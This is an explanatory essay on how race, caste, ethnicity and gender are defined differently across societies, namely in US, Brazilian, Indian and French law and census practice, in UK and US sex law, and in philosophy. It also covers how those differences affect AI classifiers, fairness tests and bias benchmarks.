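# How AI systems should handle race, caste, ethnicity and gender when societies define them differently

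## What are contested social categories, and where do AI systems use them?

Race, caste, ethnicity and gender are social categories, or groups that people sort one another into by custom or law. These categories differ between societies, so a person can change category by moving abroad. In *Race on the Move*, the sociologist Tiffany Joseph describes a Brazilian she calls Fernanda, who returned home after a year in the United States. Fernanda has light-brown skin, brown eyes and long, slightly curly, dyed-blonde hair, and she thought of herself as black. Other Brazilians saw her as white, or sometimes as a light *morena*, an informal word for people of mixed appearance. People in the United States saw her as Latino or Hispanic.

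Official forms in Brazil and the United States also classify people differently. The Brazilian census has a category, *pardo* (usually translated as brown or mixed), that roughly matches the everyday *moreno*. It was the largest group in the *2022 Census* by IBGE, Brazil's national statistics office, with 45.3% of the population. The 2020 US census had no such box. If someone wrote "Mixed" or "Brazilian" under race, the answer went into a residual group named Some Other Race, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Over Half a Million People Self-Identified as Brazilian in 2020 Census* (2023). A separate question asked about Hispanic origin, which the federal definition said required a link to Spanish culture. Brazil's links are to Portugal, so when people ticked "another Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish origin" and wrote in only "Brazilian", the Bureau normally changed their answer to "no". In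 2020 it failed to make that change in one of its large surveys, and Pew Research Center's *How a coding error provided a rare glimpse into Latino identity* used the error to see how Brazilians in the country had answered. At least 416,000 of them, or 70%, had called themselves Hispanic or Latino, compared with an official figure of 14,000 the year before.

Self-identification is a person's own statement of the category they belong to. Ascription is the assignment of a person to a category by someone or something else, such as a neighbour, an official or a computer model. Joseph, who is African American and has always identified as black, found during her fieldwork that Brazilians usually assumed she was *parda* or *morena*. Whether to treat self-identification as correct and ascription as mistaken depends on the purpose. An employer who discriminates, for example, acts on the category he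 ascribes to the applicant. The philosopher Anthony Appiah, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on race, holds that a racial label works as a social identity only when people ascribe it to others, identify with it themselves, and treat one another differently because of it.

Any dataset or test that uses such categories needs a label ontology, which is the list of categories it allows and the rules for assigning people to them. The rules can matter as much as the list. Brazil's 2022 census kept the same five categories, but enumerators now had to read a short definition to anyone who answered "Asian" and ask them to confirm. The Asian count fell by 59.2% from the previous census, and an analyst at IBGE thinks the extra question contributed to the drop.

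When nobody has recorded a person's category, people often guess it from a proxy, such as a surname or district. Country of birth is a common proxy, but the UK government's Race Disparity Unit advises against it in *Comparing ethnicity data for different countries* (Data in government, 2022), because it gives no information about the diversity within a country. For example, someone born in Brazil could be *preto*, *pardo* or *branco* (black, brown or white in the census's terms).

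### Race, ethnicity, caste and gender

Philosophers still argue over whether races are real in any sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Stephen Cornell and Douglas Hartmann's definition of a race as a group that its members or others regard as distinct because of shared physical characteristics they believe to be inherent. They define ethnicity as a sense of common ancestry based on culture, language, religion or claimed kinship. One race usually includes many ethnicities, so people whom Americans class as Black may be Igbo, Zulu or Haitian. Outsiders typically impose race, while people have more choice over their ethnicity. A white American with Irish ancestors can decide whether to identify as Irish but has much less say over being white. The distinction between race and ethnicity is not always clear, since US statistics treat "Hispanic" as an ethnicity, yet many Americans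 treat Hispanic people as a race.

Caste is membership by birth in a ranked group, and in India the one English word covers two systems. Varna is the fourfold scheme of the Brahmanical texts: Brahmins, Kshatriyas, Vaishyas and Shudras. A jati is one of the thousands of local, mostly hereditary communities that make up the caste system in practice. Most people marry within their jati, and many jatis have a traditional occupation or home region. Muslims, Christians and Sikhs have them as well as Hindus. Some jatis straddle two varnas, so a dataset with four caste labels describes the texts better than it describes a village. (Indian law works with yet another set of groups, for the purpose of reserving places in education and government jobs.)

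The World Health Organization's *Gender* defines gender as the socially constructed characteristics of women, men, girls and boys, including norms and roles, which vary between societies and over time. Sex refers to biological and physiological characteristics. Technical work often treats the two as the same. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes gender classification as assigning male and female labels to biometric samples such as photographs of faces, but notes that "sex" would have been the more appropriate word. It uses only these two labels, which leaves out the third-gender categories that some societies recognize.

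### How societies disagree

Societies sometimes disagree about which categories to list. US federal statistics include "American Indian or Alaska Native" as a minimum category, which hardly any other country needs. British forms distinguish white British from white Irish, which would puzzle respondents in most other places. These differences are at least easy to see by comparing the forms.

Differences are easier to overlook when two societies use the same word but draw its boundary differently. The United States and the United Kingdom both have a "white" category. The US census has counted people of Iranian, Egyptian or Lebanese origin as white. In the 2011 census of England and Wales, according to Data in government, people who gave their ethnicity as Iranian mostly fell into the Asian or "other" groups. A table comparing "white" unemployment in the two countries would look correct even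 though its two columns covered different populations.

Some societies object to using the category at all. French law forbids collecting ethnicity data except in special circumstances, and researchers there use information such as names, geographic origin or previous nationality. The law is unusually strict, but many other countries also lack figures on race or ethnicity. In a 2018 survey of 41 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, all 41 recorded some form of migrant status, 17 recorded ethnic identity and only 8 recorded racial identity. A developer who wanted to check a system against official race statistics would find none in most of these countries.

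People in the same country also disagree in these ways. Joseph reports that when Brazilian universities began to reserve places for black, *pardo* and Indigenous applicants, the journalist and sociologist Ali Kamel argued that the quotas were an American import that would turn a society of black, *pardo* and white people into one of only black and white people. According to IBGE's guidance for the 2022 census, respondents may also interpret the five census categories differently and choose one based on family origin, skin colour, facial features or community.

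### Where a model meets a category

Social categories appear in the labels in an AI system's data, the guesses it makes about individuals, the tests of whether it is fair, and the text and images it produces.

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to assign each input to one category on a fixed list. For race classifiers that use photographs of faces, the people pictured seldom supply the labels. Khan and Fu explain in *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) that annotators mostly look at a picture and ascribe a race to it. The scheme the researchers found in common use has four labels (East Asian, South Asian, White and Black) and borrows in part from US census categories. A classifier trained on such a dataset learns the annotators' working rules, including any they never wrote down. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each of four datasets that used these labels,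 and the classifiers often gave the same face different labels.

The scheme has no obvious place for Indigenous Americans, people from the Middle East and North Africa, or people of mixed descent. A classifier that uses it could label a photograph of Fernanda "Black", which is her own answer, or "White", which is what many of her neighbours would say. It could not label her *parda* or Latino, because the scheme has neither category.

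The most direct use is guessing which category a person belongs to. Gender classifiers have been used in surveillance, advertising displays and image search, where people may never learn that they were classified. Giggle, an app meant only for women, ran facial recognition on each new user to decide whether she was a woman before letting her in. *Facing Identity* (2024) criticizes the underlying idea that a face can reveal gender as an objective fact, and cites research in which people's own sense of their identity did not match the computer's classification. In the terms above, Giggle let ascription overrule self-identification, so a user who identified as a woman was excluded if the software classified her otherwise.

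A group fairness test compares a system's error or approval rates between social categories, so its result depends on how those categories are defined. Suppose a bank's model approves 800 of 1,000 applicants of European origin, 100 of 200 Iranian applicants, and 600 of 1,000 applicants from all other groups. In a country that counts Iranians as white, the approval rate is 75% for white applicants and 60% for the rest, a gap of 15 percentage points. In a country that counts them as "other", the rates are 80% and 58%, and the gap is about 22 points. A regulator with a threshold of 20 points would pass the bank in the first country and fail it in the second for the same lending decisions. Neither calculation shows that the bank turned away half of its Iranian applicants. As Khan and Fu point out, a test that uses only broad racial categories cannot measure bias against a particular ethnic group.

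The same holds for tests of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, that hints at a person's group through associated characteristics instead of naming it. It checks whether a model relies on a stereotype when the text leaves the answer open. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, caste had the highest average bias score of any category, at 0.60. Gender had the lowest, with several models near zero, so testing these models only for gender would have missed their caste bias.

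Finally, models sometimes introduce social categories without being asked to classify anyone. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) gave language models sentences with a missing word and recorded how they filled the gap. In one example, the sentence was about work stigmatised as "unclean", and the model filled in "Chamar", the name of a jati that upper castes long treated as untouchable. Image generators can hardly avoid making such choices, because a request for "a Brazilian woman" specifies neither skin colour nor hair, and the picture has to show both.

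### The unstated default

A company that offers one model worldwide therefore needs some definition of these categories, even if nobody there has thought about it. It could choose one and publish it, but Khan and Fu found that computer vision researchers tend to leave racial categories undefined or define them only loosely, as if their meaning were obvious. The definition used is then usually the one already in the data. A developer in São Paulo who downloads a face dataset with the four standard labels adopts a partly American scheme without deciding to.

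The default is harder to see in language models because there is no list to inspect. *AmchiBias* (2026) gives some idea of how it might work. It tests models on identity groups in the Indian state of Goa, in English and in Konkani, the local language, using pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which fits a stereotype. A model with no preference would favour the stereotype in about 50% of pairs. On caste, all five models scored above that in English, from 53.5% to 67.3%, although the result was statistically significant for only three. In Konkani, one model's score fell to 51.5% and two others' fell to about 44%.

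Goans have their own caste terms, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin and *Chardo* for a local equivalent of Kshatriya. *AmchiBias* tentatively attributes the Konkani scores to the models having learned mostly from text that uses the pan-Indian words instead. If that is right, the scores are poor evidence of fairness, because the models may have absorbed the same caste stereotypes but failed to recognize the Goan names for the groups.

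## Who defines these categories in law, and how do the definitions change?

Governments write many of the category lists that AI developers use, though France mostly avoids having one. Face datasets, for example, have borrowed categories from the US census. Countries also differ in who decides which category a person belongs to. Americans choose their own when they fill in a census form, while in India a local official issues a caste certificate. Brazilians who apply for a reserved university place declare their colour, and a panel then looks at them and accepts or rejects the declaration.

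### The United States

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, publishes the US list as Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. Federal agencies that collect data on race or ethnicity must follow it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), OMB makes the final decision on any change after civil servants from across the government review the standard and the public comments. OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* calls the categories "socio-political constructs" and tells agencies not to use them to decide who is eligible for a federal program.

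The first version of the directive, from 1977, had four races and a separate category for Hispanic origin. Agencies needed common categories largely because they had new civil rights laws to enforce. For people of mixed descent, the directive relied on ascription, telling agencies to use the category that best reflected how the person's community saw them. A 1997 revision made self-identification the preferred method and let people mark more than one race. It also split "Asian or Pacific Islander" into two categories, though the move to self-identification arguably mattered more.

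The 1997 standard still has separate questions for Hispanic origin and race, and many people find no race category that fits them. OMB (2024) reported that in the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino, over 23 million people, either gave no race or were classified as Some Other Race alone. The roughly 3.5 million people who wrote in a Middle Eastern or North African origin had a different problem, because the Census Bureau counted most of them as white under its rules.

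In 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget replaced its separate questions on race and ethnicity with one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and an instruction to select all answers that apply. Hispanic or Latino is now listed alongside categories such as Black, White and Asian. Middle Eastern or North African is a new category, bringing the total to seven. By default, agencies must also collect data on more detailed groups within each category, such as Lebanese or Iranian.

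Supporters rely mainly on the Census Bureau's own tests. The largest, in 2015, covered about 1.2 million homes. The Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force (2026), a network of census researchers and users, summarised the results in a submission to the government. A combined question with detailed checkboxes cut "Some Other Race" answers to about 1%. When the form included a Middle Eastern and North African box, 79% of people with origins there ticked it, and the share of them who reported only "White" fell from 85.5% to 20%. Most of them had apparently been choosing "White" because the form offered no closer option.

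The tests also showed how much answers depend on details of the form. Some commenters wanted the new category to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese, but most people who identified with those groups did not choose it when it was offered. When a later test added a note that people could report more than one group, fewer people did so, and OMB left the note out.

Some people who wanted better data on race opposed the combined question because they thought it would make the data worse. A person who is both black and Latino might tick only "Hispanic or Latino", which would shrink the count of Afro-Latinos. In the 2015 test, the estimated number of Afro-Latinos did not differ significantly between the two formats. But in a smaller set of more detailed interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants chose only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question, although they had selected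 both identities when they were recruited. OMB adopted the question anyway and made the problem a priority for research. The large test is better evidence about the total, but the interviews suggest that the total may leave out people who would call themselves black if the form asked separately.

Conservative opponents object on different grounds. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) quotes the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russell Vought, which called the 2024 standard "a more elaborate apparatus for classifying citizens by race" and argued that finer categories generate more grievances and more programs to address them. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's policy agenda, warned that the data could be skewed to favour progressive politics. Evidence that people find the new categories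 easier to use does not address the objection that the state should not sort people by race. But the 1997 standard also sorts people by race, so this objection is a weak reason for returning to it.

In September 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget extended the deadline for agencies to change their forms to match the revised federal standard on race and ethnicity, from March 2029 to 28 September 2029. It also postponed the deadline for agencies' plans, first to March 2026 and then to March 2027. In December 2025, the US chief statistician, Mark Calabria, said that the administration was reviewing the standard and how it had been approved, according to NHPR's *Trump official signals potential rollback of changes to census racial categories*.

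The Census Bureau had planned to put the new question in the 2027 edition of its largest survey, the American Community Survey. In May 2026 it said it would use the 1997 standard instead, citing the later date for agency plans. The decision appeared in a supporting document filed with OMB. The Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force pointed out that the Bureau's notice in the government's official journal that month did not mention the decision, and that OMB had postponed only the plans, so the September 2029 deadline for the forms still stood. The 2024 standard is therefore still official policy, but the main source of annual population data does not follow it. Some other agencies have already changed their surveys, so federal datasets from the same year can differ on whether an Iranian American is counted as white.

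In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed a larger change: to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census, although every census since 1790 has covered race in some form. The Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that a count meant to divide up seats in Congress should be "colorblind". According to Contreras's *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (2026), the Bureau also expects more people to return a shorter form. The Bureau could still get race data from the American Community Survey and government records. Civil rights advocates object that relying on records would let the government decide people's race for them. That would be a move back from self-identification towards ascription, but the proposal does not say whether records would replace people's own answers.

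The public sent nearly 150,000 comments, and most opposed the rule, which would also leave many noncitizens out of the count used to divide up House seats. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) lists 153 House Democrats against it and 45 House Republicans in favour. Commenters are not a representative sample of the public, so the totals show little about what Americans in general want. The Bureau must send the census topics to Congress by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026). Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) notes that Congress has the final say over the census and that a new president could reverse the plans in 2029.

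### India

Indian law reserves places for three administrative groups. The Scheduled Castes are mostly jatis that others treated as untouchable. The Scheduled Tribes are communities that the state recognises as tribal. The Other Backward Classes (OBCs) are other groups that the state considers socially and educationally disadvantaged. The president issues the lists of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes for each state, and after that only Parliament can change them. To claim a reserved place, a person needs a certificate from a local official, who checks family documents against the list.

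Because the lists differ by state, the same jati can have a different legal status in different states. Dhobis, whose traditional occupation is washing clothes, are a Scheduled Caste in Uttar Pradesh and an Other Backward Class in Maharashtra. A Scheduled Caste family that moves to another state generally cannot use that status to apply for reserved places there.

In India, Scheduled Caste status also depends on religion. A presidential order of 1950 restricted it to Hindus, and Parliament extended it to Sikhs in 1956 and Buddhists in 1990. Christians and Muslims from the same jatis are still excluded, although Scheduled Tribe status has no religious limit. Defenders of the exclusion usually argue that untouchability came from Hindu society and that Christianity and Islam do not recognise caste. Critics reply that neighbours, employers and even fellow worshippers often still treat converts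 as untouchable. In 2022 the government appointed a commission under a former chief justice, K. G. Balakrishnan, to study whether to extend the status to converts to other religions.

Sharma (2026), in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*, explains that "OBC" (Other Backward Classes) is an administrative category rather than the name of a caste, and that the constitution uses the phrase "classes of citizens". When the phrase "backward class" was debated during the drafting of the constitution, T. T. Krishnamachari asked whether backwardness meant poverty, lack of education or birth. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, answered that local governments would identify the communities.

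India now has a central OBC list, divided by state, and the states keep separate lists for their own purposes. The two do not always match. Delhi's own list includes Jats, a traditionally farming community, but the central list for Delhi does not. A Jat student there can claim an OBC place at a college run by the Delhi government but not at a central university in the same city. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a recent constitutional amendment had taken away the states' power to keep lists, and Parliament restored that power within about three months. Better-off OBC families, the "creamy layer", do not qualify for central reservations. A dataset that records only "OBC: yes" does not show which government's list applies or whether the person can use the status.

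None of these lists covers every caste, and India has not published a full national count since the colonial census of 1931, which recorded 4,147 castes. The government tried again in 2011 with the Socio-Economic and Caste Census, which let people give any answer. The Wire reports that it produced over 4.6 million different caste names, partly because of spelling and regional variation. No government has published the caste results. In 2021 the Ministry of Social Justice told the Supreme Court that the raw numbers were not useful, according to NDTV's *Census Asks 40 Questions. Why Number 10 Is A Battleground*. People had given clan and sub-caste names, and several hundred entries held a number or a symbol instead of a name.

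The eastern state of Bihar avoided this in its 2022–23 survey by giving enumerators a fixed list of a little over 200 castes. The list grouped related names, so that Ahirs and Gwalas, for example, counted as Yadavs. A fixed list produces tidier data, but whoever writes it has to decide in advance which communities are the same. Bihar's list also gave transgender people their own caste code, number 22, and activists objected that being transgender is not a caste.

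The national government has returned to an open-ended question about caste for Census 2027. It published the questionnaire on 14 August 2026, and Question 10 reads "Scheduled Caste (SC)/ Scheduled Tribe (ST)/Caste", according to Down To Earth (2026). People who belong to neither scheduled group state their caste in their own words. The Wire, citing the *Indian Express*, reports that enumerators will have no drop-down menu and will not try to fit surnames or sub-castes into broader castes. The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026) reported that enumeration was due to run through September 2026 in snow-bound Himalayan areas and to follow in 2027 in the rest of the country.

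The hard part is turning the answers into categories afterwards, which takes a crosswalk, a rule that converts the names people give into the names on an official list. One person may answer with a jati, another with its local synonym and a third with a surname that several jatis share. Bhardwaj (2026) reports in *Is Caste Census Only In Name?* that opposition leaders have asked how the answers can be recorded properly without lists for each state. The government has promised a digital census with a separate "Code Directory". The Mooknayak's *Why India Needs a Scientific, Transparent and Credible Caste Census* welcomes this plan but asks how officials will map synonyms, treat sub-groups, handle answers that match nothing and decide which castes count as OBC.

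It is unclear from public accounts of the plan whether clerks or software will do the matching. The census is digital and the country has more than 1.4 billion people, so some automation would be unsurprising. Software could correct differences in spelling, but if it merged two communities, it would be classifying them as the same caste, which their members may dispute. In *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* (2026), C. Chandramouli, who ran the 2011 census, argues for stronger legal rules on who collects and uses caste data, and how and why.

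### Brazil

Brazil's statistics office, IBGE, keeps a much shorter list: *branco*, *preto*, *pardo*, *amarelo* (literally yellow, for people of East Asian origin) and *indígena*. The first three were in the 1872 census. The census added *amarelo* in 1940, after large-scale immigration from Japan, and *indígena* in 1991. The military government left the question out in 1970. In the census, people declare their own colour and nobody overrules them.

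The declaration became more valuable once it could help someone get a university place or a government job. A 2012 law requires federal universities to reserve half their places for students from public schools, and to give *preto*, *pardo* and Indigenous students a share of those places that reflects their share of the state's population. A 2023 amendment added quilombolas, members of communities founded largely by people who had escaped slavery. A June 2025 law raised the reserved share of federal civil service jobs from 20% to 30% and extended the quota to Indigenous people and quilombolas. For quotas, the law combines *pretos* and *pardos* into one group, *negros*, usually translated as black. This group was a majority of the population in the 2022 census.

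Universities soon faced complaints that white applicants were declaring themselves *pardo*. Many now use a verification commission, and the federal civil service requires one. The Supreme Court approved such checks in 2017, as long as they respected applicants' dignity and let them contest the result. Federal rules issued in 2018 for civil service applicants called for a commission of five members of varied gender and colour, who judged only visible features. The commission could not consider ancestry, old photographs or earlier official decisions. It filmed the procedure, gave applicants the benefit of reasonable doubt and allowed an appeal.

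The argument for judging by appearance is that Brazilians who discriminate mostly react to how a person looks, so a quota meant to compensate for that treatment should depend on how strangers see the applicant. Some commenters on the US revision similarly said that observed race measures something different from self-identification and can be useful for studying discrimination.

Strangers disagree about a person's race, especially about who is *pardo*. In 2007 the University of Brasília, which then judged applicants from photographs, accepted one identical twin as black and rejected his brother, then reversed the rejection after an appeal. In-person commissions should make fewer such mistakes, but they cannot eliminate disagreement. Fernanda, the woman in Joseph's book, could pass or fail depending on who sat on the panel. A commission is still easier to justify than an unexplained guess,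 because the applicant knows about it and can appeal.

### France

Article 1 of the French constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. French authorities have generally taken this to mean that the state should not sort citizens into ethnic groups. The ban on collecting ethnicity data is in the country's data protection law, which lists exceptions such as express consent. Storing such data unlawfully can bring up to five years in prison. (European Union law adds separate limits on AI systems that infer race.)

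In the main constitutional ruling, from 2007, France's Constitutional Council struck down a provision that Parliament had passed to make it easier to study diversity and discrimination. Its first reason was procedural: the provision had little to do with the immigration bill that contained it. But the Council added that such studies may use objective data and may not be based on ethnic origin or race. In later commentary, it counted substitutes such as names as objective data and said that researchers could also ask people which group they felt they belonged to. The ban is therefore narrower than often assumed. The Council ruled out a standard national list of races or ethnic groups, but researchers can still ask people whether they have suffered discrimination because of their skin colour.

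In 2025 the French census began asking where people's parents were born. Answering is optional, and some unions and human rights groups urged people to leave the question blank because they feared it could help the state sort citizens by origin. Defenders of France's refusal to record race in its census often point to the Second World War, when the authorities used registers of Jews to carry out arrests. Critics say the country cannot measure a problem it refuses to record. The new question only partly addresses their concern, because a black woman whose grandparents came from Senegal and whose parents were born in Lyon will look the same in the census as a white neighbour whose family has always lived there.

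France is committed to having no list of ethnic groups, but it makes one large exception in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. The census there asks which community people belong to, such as Kanak (the Indigenous people) or European. President Jacques Chirac objected to the question in 2003 and officials dropped it from the next census, but it returned in 2009. The territory has its own constitutional arrangements, which recognise the Kanak people, and its politics depend heavily on the balance between communities.

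### Sex and gender

The lists for sex and gender are shorter, but the same dispute arises over who decides. In the United Kingdom, two laws appeared to conflict. The Gender Recognition Act 2004 lets a transgender person obtain a certificate, normally after a diagnosis of gender dysphoria and two years of living in the acquired gender. The certificate changes the person's legal gender "for all purposes", unless another law provides otherwise. The Equality Act 2010 bans sex discrimination but does not state whether a certificate changes a person's sex under that Act.

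The campaign group For Women Scotland sued the Scottish government for counting transgender women with gender recognition certificates towards a target for women on public boards. On 16 April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex. It reasoned that the words needed one consistent meaning throughout the Act, and that the sections on pregnancy make sense only if "woman" refers to biological sex. It also noted that certificates are confidential, so an organisation running a women's service could not tell which transgender women had one.

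Transgender people are still protected from discrimination under a separate heading, gender reassignment. But a transgender woman with a gender recognition certificate can now be female on her birth certificate and male under the Equality Act. Supporters of the ruling said it gave single-sex services a clear legal basis. Critics argued that it removed much of the legal effect Parliament had intended the certificate to have. A single database field for "legal sex" no longer works in Britain unless the database also records which law the field applies to.

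In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 20 January 2025 that defines sex for the federal government as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female". The order defines each sex by the type of reproductive cell it produces, and assigns people to a sex from conception. It also told agencies to remove gender identity from their forms and to issue passports that show sex as the order defines it. Previously, Americans could choose the marker on their passports, including an X. In November 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the passport policy to take effect while a legal challenge continued. The order does not bind the states, and some still issue driving licences with an X, so a person can hold a valid passport and a valid licence with different markers.

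In 2014, in a case brought by the National Legal Services Authority (NALSA), India's Supreme Court recognised a third gender. It held that people have the right to decide whether they are male, female or third gender, and that the state could not require surgery before recognising their choice. The court was especially concerned with hijras, a long-established South Asian community whose members were mostly raised as boys and live outside both male and female roles. It also told governments to treat transgender people as a socially and educationally backward class, which would make them eligible for reserved places in education and public jobs, as Other Backward Classes (OBCs) are.

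India's Transgender Persons Act of 2019 kept the right to a "self-perceived gender identity". District magistrates issued identity certificates without a medical examination, but anyone who wanted documents that said "male" or "female" needed proof of surgery. In March 2026 Parliament amended the Act and removed the right to a self-perceived identity. The new definition covers named communities such as hijras and people with intersex variations, and a medical board now advises the magistrate. A transgender man who belongs to none of the traditional communities could identify his own gender under the Supreme Court's 2014 judgment, but he may fall outside the 2026 definition.

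## Are the categories real, and can a society's definition be wrong?

India's 2026 amendment changed how the state records some transgender men. Whether it also changed their gender depends on what gender is. The same question applies to race. If people stop seeing a Brazilian woman as white when she moves to Boston, either her race has changed, somebody is wrong about it, or she never had one. Philosophers have defended all three answers.

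Whether a person belongs to a category depends on the society, the time and the purpose of the classification. Fernanda's classification changes with the society. A Lebanese American's changed over time, when the 2024 US standard removed Lebanese people from the white category. A Jat student's classification in Delhi changes with the purpose, because whether he counts as OBC depends on which college he applies to.

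### Race as a local rule

Root (2000), in *How We Divide the World*, argues that race does not travel, meaning that a person has a race at a given place only if people there use that race to divide one another. On this view, Socrates would be white in Minnesota but had no race in Athens, because the Greeks did not sort people that way. By contrast, he had a blood type whether or not anyone in Athens knew about it. Most scholars do regard race as a modern concept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although they disagree about whether there was racism in the ancient world.

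Root thinks an invented category can still be real. Theft did not exist before property laws, but criminologists can now count thefts. He thinks a social category is real because people enforce norms about how its members should live. Telephone area codes also divide Americans, but no trade excludes people because of theirs. In 1970 only 2.2% of US electricians were black, which Root attributes to norms that led unions and employers to prefer white applicants.

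Root's view also allows that people can be wrong about someone's race. The American rule classifies people by their biological parents, so someone with black parents who passes as white is still black, even if nobody finds out. But people who discriminate act on what they believe someone's race to be. Root grants that health and income correlate with perceived race, and that the distinction between actual and perceived race would matter little if he were interested only in statistics. His rule also gives no clear answer where local people disagree, as Fernanda and her neighbours do.

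### Race and gender as positions in a hierarchy

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, asks which concepts of gender and race would best serve a legitimate purpose, and allows the answer to depart from ordinary usage. This differs from studying what people ordinarily mean by "race" or investigating what their use of the word actually tracks. Her own purpose is to understand and fight injustice, and she accepts that other purposes may call for other definitions.

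She says that a society racializes a group when its members meet these conditions:

- People observe or imagine bodily features in them, and take the features as evidence of ancestry from a particular region.
- The society's prevailing ideas treat those features as a reason for the members to occupy a social position that is in fact subordinate or privileged.
- All this plays a part in keeping them in that position.

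Haslanger similarly defines a woman as someone who is subordinated because of features that people take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. Under these definitions, the Irish were once a race in the United States but no longer are, and a female person whom nobody subordinates for being female is not a woman. Haslanger accepts this and hopes for a day when there are no more women, though there would still be females.

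Haslanger did not offer this as an account of what people mean by "woman", so it is a weak objection that it would be a bizarre one. Chike Jeffers has a better objection. He thinks that races are also cultures. Black Americans might want to remain a people after racism ends, but under Haslanger's definition their race would no longer exist. In *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race* (2019), Haslanger replies that a race need not share a culture, since Americans treat Hmong, Japanese and Khmer people as one race. She thinks a "pan-ethnicity", a shared identity that develops among peoples whom others have lumped together, could outlast the hierarchy. That would preserve most of what Jeffers wants to keep, though Haslanger would not call it a race.

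Haslanger also allows a society's racial categories to apply to people outside it, within limits. Her definition covers anyone who would face the relevant treatment if they were in that society. A farmer in Myanmar who has never heard of American categories is therefore Asian relative to the United States. Root would say that she does not have that race in Myanmar. Both statements can be true, because the first is about how she would be treated in the United States and the second is about how people are classified where she lives. If a system built on US categories labels the farmer's photograph "Asian", the label may predict how Americans would see her, but it does not show how her neighbours classify people.

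The definition was built to cover many societies, but Haslanger admits in a footnote that it does not fit Brazil, where education and class help determine a person's category. She suggests modifying the condition so that appearance counts in combination with economic and educational status.

### A status that other people confer

The philosopher Ásta argues in *Categories We Live By* (2018) that other people confer social categories on a person. VanKammen and Rea, in *A Dilemma for Conferralism*, explain her view by comparison with a baseball umpire. The umpire tries to judge whether the ball passed through the strike zone, but the pitch is a strike because the umpire calls it one, even if the ball missed. Likewise, people with enough standing in a setting confer a status on someone by taking them to have a certain feature, such as African ancestry or a female body, and treating them accordingly.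 That status consists of what the person can and cannot do there.

A person's category can therefore change from one setting to another. A review of *Categories We Live By* describes trans-inclusive groups in which people try to track how someone identifies, while a sports club may go by sex assigned at birth. When the people with standing disagree about someone's category, that person has no stable status, which seems right for Fernanda in Brazil. Passing works differently on this account than on Root's. If everyone at work treats a man with black parents as white, he has the status of a white man there.

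VanKammen and Rea object that umpires need authority, which is itself a social property. If other people conferred that authority, those people needed authority too, and the chain must eventually run in a circle or stop at someone whose authority nobody conferred. The objection weakens the claim that all social properties are conferred, but it does less harm to the narrower claim about race, since hardly anyone doubts that strangers assign races to one another.

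Hochman objects more directly in *Janus-Faced Race* that Ásta's theory would imply that the women whom courts hanged for witchcraft really were witches, because their neighbours had given them that status. A defender could answer that the status was real even though the magic was not. But most people would want to say that there were no witches, and the theory makes that hard to express.

### Genetic populations, or no races at all

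Root, Haslanger and Ásta all deny that races are biological. Spencer (2014), in *A Radical Solution to the Race Problem*, argues that the American word "race" refers to biological populations. He begins with a survey in which 449 US adults disagreed about what makes someone black or white. About 54% accepted ancestry as a criterion, 49% social relations and 48% visible features. Yet Americans use the categories easily, and about 94% of people in the 2010 census identified with one of the five listed races. Spencer concludes that "race" works like a proper name, whose meaning is the thing it names, in this case the five groups on the US Office of Management and Budget's 1997 list.

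He then turns to genetics. When researchers had software divide a worldwide sample of DNA into five clusters, the result corresponded roughly to sub-Saharan Africans, Caucasians, East Asians, Native Americans and Oceanians. To compare the clusters with the official races, Spencer uses the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of members two sets share by the number in either set:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

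When Spencer counts ethnic groups as the members, he gets a perfect 1.0 for the black, American Indian and Pacific Islander categories. The figure is 0.69 for Asians and 0.57 for whites, because US forms count South Asians as Asian while the software groups them with Europeans. Spencer thinks this is close enough, but it is a large exception for a theory on which the official race and the genetic population are the same thing.

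Spencer does not claim that the populations differ much. Only 4.3% of human genetic variation lies between the five, and about 93% is between individuals within the same local population. Critics mainly dispute the number five. Kaplan (2024), in *Race and Racialized Populations*, points out that the results depend on whose DNA is sampled. When researchers sampled Africa more heavily, the software split Africans into separate clusters before it reached five, and in one set of results five of seven clusters were African. Human populations do have genetic structure, but the data do not single out the five American races.

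Spencer has since given up part of his claim. In *A More Radical Solution to the Race Problem* (2019), he says that Americans use "race" in several senses. Pollsters, for instance, treat "Hispanic" as a race, though it is not a biological population. He still thinks the official sense is biological, with membership a matter of degree. African Americans belong to the African population to an average degree of 0.81, and Yoruba Nigerians to 0.98. Jackson, in *The Perils of Polysemy*, replies that even this supposedly single official sense merges three different contexts. Spencer's argument relied on what OMB means by its words, and the 2024 standard makes it harder to defend because it lists Hispanic and Middle Eastern people alongside the older categories and calls them all socio-political constructs.

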